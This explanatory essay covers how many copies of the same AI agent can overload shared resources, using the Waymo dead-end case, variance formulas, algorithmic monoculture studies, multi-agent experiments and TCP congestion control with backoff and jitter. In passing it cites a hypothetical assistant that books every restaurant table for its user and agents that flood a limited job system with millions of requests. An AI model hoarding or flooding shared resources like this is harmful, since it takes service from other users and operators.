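# Strain on shared infrastructure when many AI agents behave identically

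## How identical behaviour becomes load on a shared resource

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as sending requests to a website, placing orders in a market or driving a car. Companies run thousands or millions of copies of the same agent, and these copies share resources that can serve only so many users at once. If the copies behave alike, their demand can concentrate in one place or at one moment. A server, market, road or office that could handle the same number of users behaving differently may then slow down, wear out or fail. The problem predates AI agents. Network engineers encountered it when several computers on one cable tried to transmit at the same time, and economists encountered it when investors with similar selling formulas sold into the same falling market.

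In a small, well-reported case in San Francisco in autumn 2021, self-driving cars repeatedly drove to the dead end of 15th Avenue, a residential street beside the Presidio park, then turned round and left. The cars were white Jaguars belonging to Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The television station KPIX ran the story on 12 October, and the next day SFist (2021), a local news site, described the cars making the same multi-point turn many times a day. Jennifer King, who lived on the street, said up to 50 cars came on some days. In CBS News' *Self-driving cars keep turning down a dead-end San Francisco street*, another neighbour said it had been going on for six to eight weeks, maybe more. Each car had a human driver aboard for emergencies, and the drivers told residents only that the car was programmed and that they were doing their job.

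Waymo told NPR (2021) that the city had put up Slow Streets signs, which discourage through traffic, on nearby Lake Street, so a car heading north on 15th Avenue beyond California Street had to make a U-turn. The software was obeying the same road rules as any driver. Both reports place the turns at the end of the street. King's driveway, which made the case famous, appears a year later in *Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere* (Chafkin, 2022), which describes a Waymo car backing out of it at 2 a.m. By this account, dozens of cars made a three-point turn there every day, and sometimes a few formed a line.

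In *Self-Driving Vehicles, Monoculture, and You*, an essay on Educated Guesswork, the network engineer Eric Rescorla discusses Chafkin's story and accepts Waymo's point that any driver may turn round in a stranger's driveway. King would hardly have minded one car, but every car did it. The usual complaint about such systems is that they save their owner time and ignore the burden on everyone else. Rescorla doubts that this fully explains the problem, since cars waiting in line for a driveway are probably not saving their owner time either. He distinguishes practices that do not scale at all, such as running an engine whose exhaust is tolerable from a few cars but causes acid rain from millions, from practices that scale well as long as not everyone picks the same one. Turning round is an example of the second, because a city has hundreds of places to do it and a fleet that used all of them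 would annoy nobody.

It is unclear which description fits 15th Avenue. If Waymo's account is right, a car that had passed California Street had no choice left. The fleet could have varied its behaviour only earlier, when deciding whether to drive up 15th Avenue, and Waymo's statement does not explain why so many cars did so.

### Volume, correlation, concentration and synchronisation

A copy is one running instance of an AI model. Copies of a model share the same weights (the numbers learned in training) and often the same instructions. An agent's policy is the rule by which it turns what it observes into an action. The rule may be random, such as "send the request now with probability one tenth, otherwise wait". A shared resource is anything that many agents use and that can serve or withstand only a limited amount of use. Its capacity is the most use it can take in a period before service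 fails or damage begins, and demand above capacity is overload. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, study the simplest version of this situation. In every round, each of N agents decides whether to ask for one unit of a resource with capacity C. If more than C agents ask, the system overloads, and if fewer ask, some capacity goes to waste.

Discussions of identical agents tend to confuse four things. Volume is the agents' total demand. Correlation is the degree to which their choices vary together, from 0 for independent choices to 1 for identical ones. Concentration means that demand piles up on one option while others sit idle, and synchronisation means that it piles up at one moment. Suppose 10,000 agents each check a website once a day. Spread evenly, they send about seven requests a minute. If they all check at nine o'clock, the daily volume is the same, but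 all 10,000 requests arrive in that minute. If the site has two servers and every agent uses the same one, demand is also concentrated, and adding a third server will not help.

Agents can overload a shared resource just by requesting it often, even when their choices are nearly uncorrelated. Mori and Johnson gave three agents access to a resource with capacity for one, and each agent's prompt described the agent as optimistic about crowds. The agents overloaded the resource in 89% of rounds, although the variations in their choices were almost uncorrelated. They requested it in roughly nine rounds out of ten, and three agents that make requests that often will collide whether or not they have anything in common.

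Correlated behaviour can also do damage when the volume of requests does not change. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave groups of nine copies a choice between two simulated servers. Server A had room for six jobs and server B for two, so a group could finish at most eight. All copies received the same correct evidence that A was working, and each received a number with no stated purpose. In one arrangement all nine members of a group had the same number, and in the other they had nine different ones. Over 24 groups, the two arrangements used the same prompts equally often and differed only in how the prompts were grouped. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, A received 160 of the 216 requests when groups shared a number and 158 when they did not. Groups with a shared number completed 5.12 jobs on average,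 while groups with different numbers completed 7.25. Sharing a number made members of a group choose alike, so that 17 groups sent every request to A and the other seven sent most of theirs to B. An operator who looked only at average demand per server would have seen almost no difference between the two arrangements.

### Why the same policy need not produce the same action

If ten thousand copies follow the same policy, "act with probability one tenth", and each draws its own random number, about 1,000 of them act in any period, with little variation. Mori and Johnson state that a common random policy is safe as long as the draws are independent. They attribute the danger to similar deterministic reasoning about a shared history.

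Copies of an agent that follow the same deterministic rule do the same thing whenever they observe the same thing. At the Slow Streets sign, for example, each car followed the same rule and made a U-turn. A language model's answers usually involve some randomness, but this may not spread out the copies' choices, because copies with the same prompt have the same probability of giving each answer. After sharing the evidence about server A, four of the five models that Ezaki and colleagues compared chose A nearly every time. Nine copies of such a model would therefore send nearly all their requests to A, even though each copy sampled its answer independently.

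If every copy always asks for server A, demand on A is high but steady, and an operator can build for it. Demand swings when the input changes and every copy responds in the same way. Ezaki and colleagues observed this with 16 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, each with one job to place. Server A could again serve six jobs a round and B two, and the copies read a common report of how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 chose A. The ten that failed to get a place then all switched to B, which had been idle, and the eight still left over all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. With both servers full, 16 jobs would have taken two rounds, but these groups took four. Each copy had a good reason to avoid the crowded server, but they all had the same reason at the same time. Without the report, copies that had failed at A mostly tried A again, and the jobs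 got done sooner.

Shared schedules also make agents act at the same time, even if the agents run different models. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can schedule repeating tasks. In the cloud version, Anthropic sets daily tasks to 9:00 a.m. local time by default, so the tasks of all users in one time zone who keep the default are scheduled for the same minute. For tasks inside a running session, Anthropic explains that many would call its servers at the same moment if each ran exactly on schedule, so the software shifts their run times, which engineers call jitter. Another company's agent with the same 9:00 a.m. default would add to the morning peak on any website that both agents visit.

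### The variance of total demand

How much correlation does it take to matter? Very little, if there are many agents, and a short derivation shows why. Let n agents each act in a given period with probability p. Write Xᵢ = 1 if agent i acts and Xᵢ = 0 if it does not, so that total demand is A = X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ, with mean np. The variance of a single Xᵢ is p(1 − p). If any two agents have correlation r, the covariance between them is r·p(1 − p). The variance of a sum is the sum of the n separate variances plus the covariances of all n(n − 1) ordered pairs, which gives

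Var(A) = np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)·r·p(1 − p) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r].

Mori and Johnson derive the same expression, in which the number of agents grows as n and the number of pairs grows roughly as n². In a large population, the pairs together contribute more than the individual agents, even if each pair contributes very little.

If 10,000 agents each act with probability 0.1 in any period, mean demand is 1,000, and a resource with a capacity of 1,100 has 10% to spare. With r = 0, the variance is 900 and the standard deviation is 30, so capacity is more than three standard deviations above the mean. With r = 0.01, the bracketed term in the formula is about 101 and the standard deviation rises to about 301, so capacity is only a third of a standard deviation above the mean.

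| Correlation r | Standard deviation of demand | Chance of demand above 1,100 | Average demand above capacity, per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0.04% | less than 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 99 | 16% | 8 |
| 0.01 | 301 | 37% | 77 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 10% | 890 |

Total demand, averaged over time, is the same in every row. With a correlation of 0.01, learning that one agent has acted raises the chance that another acted in the same period only from 10% to 10.9%. Nobody comparing two copies side by side would notice a correlation this small, but it takes the resource from almost never overloading to overloading in more than a third of periods.

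The overload chances for r below 1 assume that total demand follows a normal distribution with the mean and variance given by the formula. This is accurate enough for this many independent agents, but it is an assumption for correlated agents, because the formula doesn't determine the shape of the distribution. A natural alternative is to let the common probability p vary from period to period according to a beta distribution with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.03, while each agent still draws for itself. This again gives r = 0.01, with overload in about 34% of periods. If p instead jumps between 0.07 and 0.13 with equal chances, r is still 0.01, but every busy period overloads, which means overload in 50% of periods. Roughly a third is a fair summary for smooth variation, but the estimate is no more precise than that.

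These variants also show how a random policy can fail to protect a resource. In both, every agent makes its own private draw. But a shared signal, such as a news item, a price or a status page, moves p for all of them, and that alone produces the correlation.

In the last row of the table, correlation is perfect, so all 10,000 agents act together in one period out of ten and none act in the other nine. Overload happens less often than at r = 0.01, but when it does happen, demand is nine times capacity. Mori and Johnson argue that correlation makes overload more likely because it widens the distribution around the capacity limit. This holds in the small groups they tested, but not in general. In a large population whose average demand equals capacity, independent agents overload the resource in about half of all periods, while perfectly correlated agents with p = 0.1 overload it in only a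 tenth. The average size of the excess, shown in the last column, rises with correlation throughout the table. Whether rare, very large overloads are worse than frequent, slight ones depends on the resource.

The same formula can also be read as a count of independent decision-makers. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, a model of AI agents that manage investments, Kohli (2026) defines their effective number as n/[1 + (n − 1)r]. For the 10,000 agents above with r = 0.01, this is 99. The effective number cannot exceed 1/r, here 100, so adding more agents eventually stops smoothing out fluctuations in demand. If the agents were independent, demand would become steadier relative to its mean as their number grew. With p = 0.1 and r = 0.01, the standard deviation instead stays at about 30% of the mean however many more agents join.

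Kohli's own figure is much lower than 99. One provider accounted for 80.5% of worldwide chatbot usage in September 2026. Assuming that 40% of the variation in an agent's view comes from the individual client, Kohli calculates that the investment views of the whole layer vary like those of about 2.0 independent investors, however many clients there are. Spreading the clients perfectly over many providers would raise this only to 3.5, because models from different providers also tend to agree. These figures describe opinions about assets, which mostly move money from one asset to another. Kohli's simulations do not show market-wide selling rising with the dominance of one provider. That selling comes from synchronisation, when automated rules cut risk at the same moment.

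The formula assumes that all agents have the same p and all pairs the same r. If independent agents instead have different probabilities, the variance is the sum of each pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is smaller than it would be if they all had the average probability. In the extreme case where 1,000 agents always act and 9,000 never do, demand is exactly 1,000 in every period. A timetable that gives each agent every tenth period achieves the same steadiness more fairly. In the formula, this timetable corresponds to a slightly negative correlation, r = −1/(n − 1), which makes the bracket zero. A population can therefore achieve steadier demand than independence gives, but only if its agents differ in their roles, turns or information.

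### Why spread costs something

Variance in load matters because damage often rises faster than load, so busy periods add more damage than quiet periods prevent. If damage rose in proportion to load, ten periods at 1,000 requests would do as much harm as five at 500 and five at 1,500.

A queue is the standard example. In the simplest model, requests arrive at random at an average rate λ, a single server handles them one at a time at an average rate μ, and the average time from a request's arrival to its completion is 1/(μ − λ). If the server can handle 100 requests a second, a request takes an average of 20 milliseconds at 50 arrivals a second, 100 milliseconds at 90, and one second at 99. The 10% increase in load from 90 to 99 multiplies the delay by ten. At 100 or more arrivals a second, the queue grows without limit.

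If the load alternates between long stretches at 81 arrivals a second and equally long stretches at 99, the average load is still 90. The delay is about 53 milliseconds in the quiet stretches and 1,000 in the busy ones. The average is 526, more than five times the delay under a steady 90, because the quiet stretches shorten the delay by less than 50 milliseconds, far less than the busy ones lengthen it.

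Bunched arrivals within a stretch also lengthen waits. A common approximation makes the average wait before service proportional to (a + s)/2, where a measures how irregular the gaps between arrivals are and s measures how irregular the service times are. Both equal 1 in the simple model, and at 90 arrivals a second the wait is 90 milliseconds. If agents arrive in bursts that raise a to 5, the wait triples to 270 milliseconds, though the server is as busy as before. Clients whose requests fail may add to the load by retrying immediately, so engineers program them to wait longer after each failure and to add a random delay.

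How much harm variance does depends on how steeply damage rises with demand. If damage is proportional to the square of demand, average damage is proportional to the squared mean plus the variance. In the example with 10,000 agents, raising r from 0 to 0.01 then increases average damage by only about 9%. Damage rises far more steeply in a queue close to its limit. For some other resources, damage levels off, as when a server has crashed and further requests cannot crash it again. The perfectly correlated population in the table is better for such a resource than the slightly correlated one, because it causes overload in 10% of periods rather than 37%.

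And where there is room to spare, acting alike costs nothing at all. Ezaki and colleagues worked out the loss from sending every job to one server. With n jobs waiting, capacities a and b per round and h rounds left, it is

min{n, h(a + b)} − min{n, ha},

that is, what both servers could finish in time minus what the chosen one could. For nine jobs, capacities of six and two and a single round, the loss is two jobs. With only six jobs waiting, or with a second round before the deadline, it is zero. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 chose the same server in every decision after it had seen the evidence, in all the settings of this test, and its losses matched the formula exactly. A finding that agents behave identically is therefore no evidence of harm until someone compares their demand with the capacity in front of them and the time available.

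### Three views of the cause

Engineers, economists and AI researchers disagree about what matters most in practice. Some think sameness itself is the danger, because copies of one system err and react together, so their demand doesn't average out as a varied crowd's would. Others think a well-designed common rule protects shared resources better than variety does, since it can make every agent wait, take turns or draw at random. Still others think the real cause is sheer volume, and that automated demand is so easy to generate that it would swamp servers, offices and streets even if no two agents were alike.

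## The case that sameness itself is the danger

The argument that sameness is the danger does not depend on the agents being faulty. Its best theoretical support is a result about hiring from *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), in which two firms adopt a more accurate algorithm and both end up with worse employees. The paper uses "monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. Earlier writers had compared this to a field of identical crops that one disease can destroy, which suggests that a monoculture does well until something unexpected happens. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that it can also do harm in ordinary conditions.

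### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it. Each firm chooses to rank the candidates with either its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in a random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. Welfare is the total value of the people they hire.

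Suppose there are three candidates. Ada is worth 100 to whichever firm hires her, while Ben and Cal are worth nothing beyond their wages. Both ranking methods order Ben and Cal at random, and they place Ada as follows:

| Method | Ada first | Ada second | Ada last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluator | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Algorithm | 70% | 15% | 15% |

If both firms use the algorithm, they miss Ada only when it ranks her last, which happens 15% of the time. If both use human evaluators, the first firm to hire misses her 40% of the time. The second firm then hires Ada if its own ranking puts her first, or second behind whichever of Ben and Cal was already hired. The chance of that is 60% + 10% = 70%, so both firms miss her only 40% × 30% = 12% of the time. Expected welfare is 85 with the algorithm and 88 with the less accurate human evaluators.

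Each firm would nevertheless choose the algorithm. Against a rival with a human evaluator, a firm gets 50.5 on average if it uses the algorithm and 44 if it doesn't. Against a rival with the algorithm, it gets 42.5 if it also uses the algorithm and 40.5 if it doesn't. Both firms therefore adopt it and get 42.5 each, although each would get 44 if both used human evaluators.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem applies to any pattern of ranking errors that meets two conditions. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice in either ranking is better on average than its second choice. The second is that a firm hiring second does better on average when its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival is more likely to have left a good candidate behind. If both hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more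 accurate algorithm that each firm would choose regardless of what the other did, even though welfare would be higher if both used humans.

The theorem doesn't imply that every shared algorithm is harmful. In the example, an algorithm that ranked Ada last less than 12% of the time would beat two human evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan also give a standard ranking model, Plackett-Luce, in which sharing makes no difference. In another of their cases, with 15 candidates, the second firm does better using its rival's ranking than an equally accurate one of its own.

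The losses they calculate are mostly small. With three firms and four candidates whose values lie between 0 and 1, each firm gets about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with humans. In another example the loss is about 4%. They left open how large the loss could become. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) answers this for candidates whose value is never negative. Under broad conditions, firms that each choose the ranking method best for themselves achieve at least half of the highest possible welfare, however many firms and methods there are. The paper calls monoculture "not that bad", but losing half would still be serious. The theorem supports the case against sameness by proving that the harm is possible and that sensible choices by each user will not prevent it.

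*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) also provides field evidence that shared algorithms produce shared rejections. It examined about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics, whose models score applicants on how they play a set of online games. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models recommended rejecting 4% every time, which is more than chance would predict. In an earlier study that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms, rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier study used invented applicants, and real applicants differ more in ability. But Bommasani and colleagues calculated that at least one of the vendor's models would have recommended each applicant in their data, so none were unsuitable for everything.

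### From shared errors to shared load

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem is about selection errors and does not cover congestion. In their model, firms hire in turn, and a firm whose first choice is taken hires the next person on its list, so no firm waits in a queue or goes without a hire. Identical agents that send their requests to the same full server face congestion even if they all correctly judge which server is best.

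*Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) comes closer to that problem. In its model, firms see the same scores and decide at the same time whom to interview, and each can hold only a limited number of interviews. The scores are accurate, so a candidate with a score of 0.9 passes an interview 90% of the time. If ten firms can interview one person each and all pick the top scorer, at most one of them hires anybody. When interview capacity is very small compared with the pool of candidates, N firms that interview different people make about N times as many hires in total as N firms that all interview the same top scorers.

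Firms that anticipate their rivals spread out in this model. For example, a firm might interview the top tenth of candidates and the third tenth but skip the second, where competition is worse. To do this, it has to know how many other firms are interviewing each candidate, and Baek and colleagues show that it could need hundreds of observations to learn this from its own hiring record. So a shared algorithm causes crowding only if its users also respond to it in the same way, and the case against sameness depends on whether AI agents do.

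The literature on risks from groups of AI agents contains parts of an argument that identical agents will strain shared infrastructure. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect many agents to run on a few similar models and therefore to share biases, security weaknesses and ways of failing. They separately warn that agents could exhaust shared resources such as web services and roads, and give the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. They blame this on self-interest, which would be a problem even if every assistant were different. Sameness would make it worse, because an update that introduced the habit to one assistant would affect everyone who uses that assistant on the same day. Hammond and colleagues suggest several precautions,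 including releasing model updates gradually.

In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) imagine a bank whose fraud detection system uses five agents for redundancy, all variants of one model. Fraudsters find a pattern that the model misreads, all five agents miss it, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. If five independent agents each missed one fraud in ten, all five would miss the same fraud only once in 100,000 cases. If they fully shared a blind spot, all five would miss one fraud in ten. The report is about wrong answers inside a single organisation, but operators of shared resources also rely on users acting independently when they build for far fewer users at once than they have in total.

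Legal scholars have extended the worry to whole markets. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue that competing firms' agents may settle on the same strategy without any agreement between the firms, if they run on similar models with overlapping training data. They expect the resulting herding to be stronger and faster than before, a concern that financial regulators share. They overstate the contrast with humans when they claim that correlated human behaviour is always intentional, since commuters fill the roads at eight in the morning without agreeing to. Any difference between AI agents and people here is more likely to be in how closely and quickly they move together.

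Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) links sameness to load most directly. In one experiment, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a computer game together, and 18 of them gave their separate version of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop", though they could have chosen any name. The company's researchers expect that agents which make similar decisions about resources will cause sudden scarcity. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth. They had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

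In that run, the agents chose the same ruinous tactic, but this doesn't show that their sameness caused the overload. Ten otherwise unrelated programs, each sending 30 requests a second, would send 2.4 million in a little over two hours. The researchers also expect agents in real use to vary more than theirs did, because those agents will have different backgrounds and won't all run on Anthropic's models.

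### Why so few models

This would matter little if the world's agents ran on hundreds of unrelated models, but Hammond and colleagues expect only a few, because few organisations can afford to train a leading model. Copying a finished model is cheap by comparison, so a developer can spread the training cost over millions of copies. Reid and colleagues add that giving each agent a different model takes effort and makes the agents harder to maintain and predict. Kleinberg and Raghavan's example suggests that even a firm that understood the collective harm would choose the best algorithm available.

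The number of developers could still grow. Hammond and colleagues themselves note that newcomers such as the Chinese company DeepSeek have produced leading models more cheaply. But more developers wouldn't necessarily make the models more independent of one another. Reid and colleagues point out that models from different companies often have the same basic design, similar training methods and much of the same training data.

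### Four claims and what would count against them

The case comes down to four claims that evidence could contradict:

- Claim 1: Copies of an agent act alike even when acting alike hurts them.
- Claim 2: The harm grows as a larger share of agents runs on the same model.
- Claim 3: Tests on a single agent cannot reveal the harm.
- Claim 4: Variety among agents lowers the risk.

Claim 1 requires that copies behave alike even when they would gain by differing, so it is not enough to show that they resemble each other when nothing is at stake. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) separates the similarity that agents show by default from the similarity that remains once incentives change. The language models tested adjusted to incentives, but they were worse than people at staying different when differing was rewarded. The claim would fail if copies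 with the same prompt and information, told that they would gain by choosing differently from each other, spread out as well as agents that each chose at random.

Testing claim 2 requires holding the total number of agents fixed, because adding agents also adds volume. In the earlier calculation, 10,000 agents each act with probability 0.1. If agents on one popular model have a correlation of 0.01 with each other and all other pairs are independent, the standard deviation of demand is 67 when a fifth of the agents use that model, 124 when two fifths do, and 301 when all do. The extra variance rises roughly with the square of the model's share, because it comes from pairs of agents that both use it. If demand became no more variable as one model's share rose, that would count as evidence against the claim. Kohli's simulations of investment agents provide evidence of this kind, since market-wide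 selling did not rise with the dominance of one provider. Bommasani and colleagues' data cannot settle the question for hiring, because they come from a single vendor.

Claim 3 is popular in the literature on groups of agents. Reid and colleagues warn that a group of agents may be unsafe even if each agent is safe. Hammond and colleagues warn that a system can work as intended on its own and still contribute to serious harm across a network. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson accepts that tests on one agent might reveal the same worrying behaviour but argues that they cannot show how a group would develop.

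The claim is too strong as stated. An engineer who finds that one agent nearly always picks server A can predict that its copies will crowd that server, and Ezaki and colleagues' formula gave the exact losses for Claude Haiku 5.5. Prediction is harder when agents see the crowding and react, because each agent's next choice depends on what the others did. The claim is plausible for those cases, and for tests that check only whether an agent's answer is correct. It would be wrong there too if repeated tests on single agents reliably predicted how groups behave over many rounds.

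There is already evidence against claim 4. Hammond and colleagues recommend diversifying agents and their underlying models, and Anderson wants the systems that monitor agents to come from different model families. But *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that neither mixing models nor rerunning the same model with different random seeds stopped groups of agents from converging when they reviewed code, assessed job applicants or judged scientific papers. This counts against the hope that buying from several suppliers is enough. However, the agents saw one another's assessments between rounds, so some of the convergence came from discussion, and none of the tasks involved a resource that could overload.

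A defender of claim 4 can reply that the mixed models were still too alike, since Ganesh and colleagues themselves report that different families often have the same blind spots. This reply is fair only if the defender says in advance how to measure variety. Otherwise, every failure of a mixed group can be blamed on too little variety. For load, the natural measure is the correlation between agents' demands. If mixing models lowers that correlation while volume stays the same, and overloads become neither rarer nor smaller, claim 4 is wrong.

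## The case that common rules can protect a shared resource

The internet is the best example of common rules protecting a shared resource. Billions of devices share its cables and routers, and no central office decides who may send data and when. Most of the devices use similar rules to decide how fast to send, and these rules make them slow down when part of the network fills up. If each device used its own rule, those with badly designed rules could make the network unusable for everyone. However, the early internet also had common rules, and they caused it to fail.

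### The congestion collapse of 1986

In October 1986, the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards away, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. A page of text that had taken half a second to send now took nearly seven minutes. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) calls this the first of a series of "congestion collapses" and describes the fix Jacobson developed with Michael Karels of the university.

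The computers sent data using TCP, a set of rules that is still in use. A sender splits its data into packets, and the receiver acknowledges the packets that arrive. The sender's window is the number of packets it may have in transit at once. If a packet is not acknowledged before a timer runs out, the sender assumes it is lost and sends it again.

The timers were too short for a busy network. The TCP specification suggested waiting about twice the average round-trip time, but Jacobson calculated that this works only up to about 30% of capacity. Above that, timers ran out while packets were still waiting in a queue. Senders then retransmitted packets that would have arrived anyway, which lengthened the queue and made more timers run out.

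In a revised version of the paper, Jacobson and Karels (1988) report that gateways, the machines that join networks together, were by then commonly dropping 10% of incoming packets. They blame much of the trouble on how programmers had implemented TCP, because the obvious implementations responded wrongly to congestion. The computers were just as alike after the repair, but their common rule now removed traffic from a full network instead of adding it.

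### Additive increase and multiplicative decrease

Jacobson's starting point was that a sender in steady operation should put a new packet into the network only when an old one has left. An acknowledgement is the sign that one has left. The sender must also find out how many packets the path can hold, which it does as follows:

1. It starts with a window of one packet and adds one for every acknowledgement. The window therefore doubles with each round trip, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8.
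2. If an acknowledgement does not arrive in time, the sender takes this as a sign of congestion. It records half its current window as a threshold and starts again from one packet.
3. Up to the threshold, the window doubles with each round trip as before.
4. Above the threshold, the sender adds only 1/w for each acknowledgement, where w is the current window. About w acknowledgements arrive per round trip, so the window grows by one packet per round trip until the next loss.

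A sender that loses a packet at a window of 16 is back at 8 after three round trips, then grows to 9, 10, 11 and so on. The halving is the multiplicative decrease, and the slow growth is the additive increase. Senders can reasonably treat a missing packet as a sign of congestion because on most paths fewer than 1% of packets were damaged in transit.

The increase is slower than the decrease because a network fills quickly and empties slowly, so congestion from overshooting takes a long time to clear. Jacobson argues that senders would constantly overshoot if they increased their traffic by a percentage instead of a fixed amount. He acknowledges that parts of the design rest on rough reasoning, and he argues for fixed increases without a proof.

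Combining equal additions with halving also tends to even out the senders' shares. Suppose a path can hold 25 packets, and two senders have windows of 20 and 6. Both lose packets and halve their windows, to 10 and 3. (This leaves out the restart from one packet.) Each then adds one packet per round trip until they reach 17 and 10, exceed the limit again, and halve to 8.5 and 5. The gap between them has shrunk from 14 to 7 to 3.5, because halving cuts the gap and equal additions don't change it. If both had grown by the same percentage instead, the larger window would have stayed more than three times the size of the smaller one.

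Jacobson tested the new rule on four pairs of machines that shared one slow link, with windows large enough to provoke congestion. Under the old rule, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets sent were repeats, about a quarter of the link's capacity was wasted, and one connection got a sixteenth of the speed of another. Under the new rule, 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats and the connections used the whole link. They still shared the link unevenly, with two getting 8 kilobytes a second and the other two 4.5, because the slower two were sending to machines with older software, which acknowledged packets in batches and so made the senders transmit in bursts.

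Another way to prevent overload is to require every computer to get the network's permission before it sends data. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* explains that the internet did not do this because its designers wanted it to join many kinds of separately managed networks, and they could not assume that every network could grant or refuse permission. The computers at each end of a connection therefore had to prevent overload themselves.

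### Why clients should wait at random

A TCP sender that repeatedly loses the same packet also waits longer before each retry, usually twice as long, a method called exponential backoff. Programs that call a server often do the same after a failed request. Doubling the wait is not enough if all the programs fail together, as happens when a busy server restarts and every client tries to reconnect. Rescorla calls this kind of restart an "avalanche restart" on Educated Guesswork.

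Suppose 1,000 clients lose their connection at the same moment, and the server can accept 100 a second and turns away the rest.

| When clients retry | Requests sent | Time until the last client gets through |
|---|---|---|
| All together, once a second | 5,500 | 10 seconds |
| All together, after waits of 1, 2, 4, 8… seconds | 5,500 | 17 minutes |
| Each at a random moment within 20 seconds | about 1,000 | 20 seconds |
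| Each at a random moment within 1 second, then within 2, 4, 8… | about 2,900 | 15 seconds |

When all the clients retry together, 1,000 requests arrive and 100 succeed, then 900 arrive and 100 succeed, and so on for ten waves. Doubling the wait before each retry delays the tenth wave until 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 seconds after the failure, but the total number of requests stays the same.

If each client instead picks a random moment in a 20-second window, an average of 50 requests arrive each second, with a standard deviation of about 7, and the server almost never rejects one. But this works only because 20 seconds suits 1,000 clients, and a client usually has no information about how many others there are. Starting with a one-second window and doubling it after each failed attempt solves that problem. In the first second, 100 of the 1,000 clients get through. Over the next two seconds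 200 of the remaining 900 do, over the next four seconds 400 of the remaining 700 do, and the last 300 get through easily in the next eight seconds.

The first row of the table is the fastest only because the calculation leaves out the work of refusing requests. A real server has to do some work for each refusal and may crash again.

Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* also explains that backoff alone often helps less than expected because clients that failed together retry together. Amazon's engineers add random delays, or jitter, to retries and consider adding it to timers and scheduled jobs. On two of the company's cloud services, they found that many customers' machines sent their regular requests in the first few seconds of a minute, or just after midnight. Spreading these requests out let the services do the same work with fewer servers. For scheduled jobs, the engineers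 give each machine its own delay, which stays the same every time so that they can recognise a recurring problem. Identical programs can therefore share a rule safely without fresh random numbers, provided each gives the rule a different input.

Such a rule also spreads easily. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, popularised jitter in his 2015 blog post *Exponential Backoff And Jitter*. According to a 2023 update to the post, most of the company's software kits now support jitter when retrying requests. Programmers who use these kits can get the protection without thinking about congestion.

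Backoff and jitter mostly delay requests. *What is Backoff For?* (Brooker, 2022) argues that this helps with a short spike but does nothing about lasting overload unless it reduces the total work. Its example is a website with a million customers who each visit about once a day. If one customer's browser waits before retrying, the other customers still arrive on schedule. With 120 new requests a second and capacity for 100, the backlog grows by 72,000 an hour even if every client backs off. Backoff does reduce work when a limited number of clients, such as TCP senders, each finish one request before starting the next, because a waiting client sends nothing else. Jacobson noted in 1988 that, in theory, even exponential backoff can't guarantee stability for an unlimited number of users.

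Retries can also multiply. If a request passes through five layers of software and each makes three attempts, a failing database at the bottom receives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 requests instead of one. Amazon therefore usually retries at only one layer and limits how many retries each client can make. An AI agent that repeats failed tasks adds another layer of retries, on top of any added by a tool that repeats failed calls.

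### How routers fall into step

Machines can also synchronise without a crash or a shared schedule to start them off. Routers, which direct packets through a network, regularly send one another messages about which routes are available, each on its own timer. *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* (Floyd and Jacobson, 1994) showed that routers switched on at different moments can still end up sending these messages at the same time, contrary to what engineers had assumed.

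In the model, a router whose timer runs out prepares its own message, processes any messages that arrive meanwhile, and only then resets the timer. If router B's timer runs out while router A is still busy, each has to deal with the other's message as well as its own, so both finish and reset their timers at the same moment. Larger groups have more messages to process, so they take longer over each round. A group of five falls about 0.4 seconds further behind the single routers every round, until its busy period overlaps with theirs and they join the group.

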